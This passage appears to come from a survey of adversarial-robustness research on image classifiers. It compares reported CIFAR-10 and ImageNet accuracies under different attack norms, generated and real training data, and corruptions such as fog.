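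Replacing the last layer of a trained network has produced larger gains, but the evidence is weaker. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes a new layer that chooses the nearest of several class centres, much as the Tsinghua group's centre loss did. It calculates the centres partly from other images in the same batch. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The paper acknowledges that the layer disrupts gradients, so its tests attack simpler versions of the network. But the original network's robust accuracy was 74.1% in those tests, higher than its 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the tests are not especially strong. The improvement needs to be tested with an independent attack before it can count as a record.

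*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) changes a network's internal signals during adversarial training instead. The method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks by five percentage points on CIFAR-10. The main comparisons use a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10, so they don't show whether the method would help the much larger networks at the top of the leaderboard.

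### Other attack sizes and norms

All the records above use the attack budget that the networks trained against. Huang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 under a smaller ℓ∞ budget and under the ℓ2 threat model:

| Network | Generated images | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 78.58% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 88.38% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
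| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 89.71% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 91.10% | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| ViT-B/2 with diffusion features | 50 million | 91.74% | 72.03% | 73.68% |

A network trained with 20 million generated images had higher robust accuracy than a larger one trained with none, by 12 points at 8/255, ten at 2/255 and eight under ℓ2. Much of the benefit therefore extends to attacks the network was not trained against. Wang and colleagues' record network beats their WRN-28-10 by 3.4 points at 8/255 but is half a point worse under ℓ2. When trained directly against ℓ2 attacks, their method reached 84.86%, about 11 points more than the best network in the table achieves under ℓ2.

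*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms for ten leaderboard models. Its list of models attributes Peng and colleagues' 71.07% to the wrong paper, so the 23.5-point figure needs some caution, but the direction of the gap agrees with Huang and colleagues' results.

On ImageNet, generated images now help more than they did for DeepMind in 2021, when five million of them added only 0.9 points. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, four million images from a newer diffusion model raised robust accuracy under attacks of size 4/255 from 49.40% to 54.34% for a ConvNeXt-B and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a ViT-B/16. Both networks had already been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so these gains came on top of outside data. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 2, the images raised the ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered the ViT-B/16's by 2.5. Adding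 the diffusion features raised the ViT-B/16 to 55.81% under the same ℓ2 attacks, above the 53.26% it reached without generated images.

Architecture also affects robustness to attacks not used in training. Singh and colleagues found that an ImageNet network was more robust to such ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks when a few convolutional layers replaced its first stage, which cuts the image into patches.

Training on far more real data has produced much larger gains than training on generated images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024), from a different group, trained very large transformers on photographs and captions collected from the web. It raised ImageNet robustness by 11 to 14 points over earlier results under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 threat models. However, these gains depend on outside photographs, which the generated-image methods were meant to do without.

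### Fog, blur and other ordinary changes

Robustness to small pixel changes is a poor guide to robustness against any one kind of ordinary damage. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy fog, compared with 22.0% for Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network and 31.1% for Carmon and colleagues' network, which had half a million extra photographs. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training, which does help on average across all corruption types. Fog mainly lowers contrast across the whole picture, which changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255.

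More training data improves resistance to a wider range of changes, but slowly. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against random noise, masks, altered objects, corruptions and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the rate at which these changes caused errors by about 3.2% on average.
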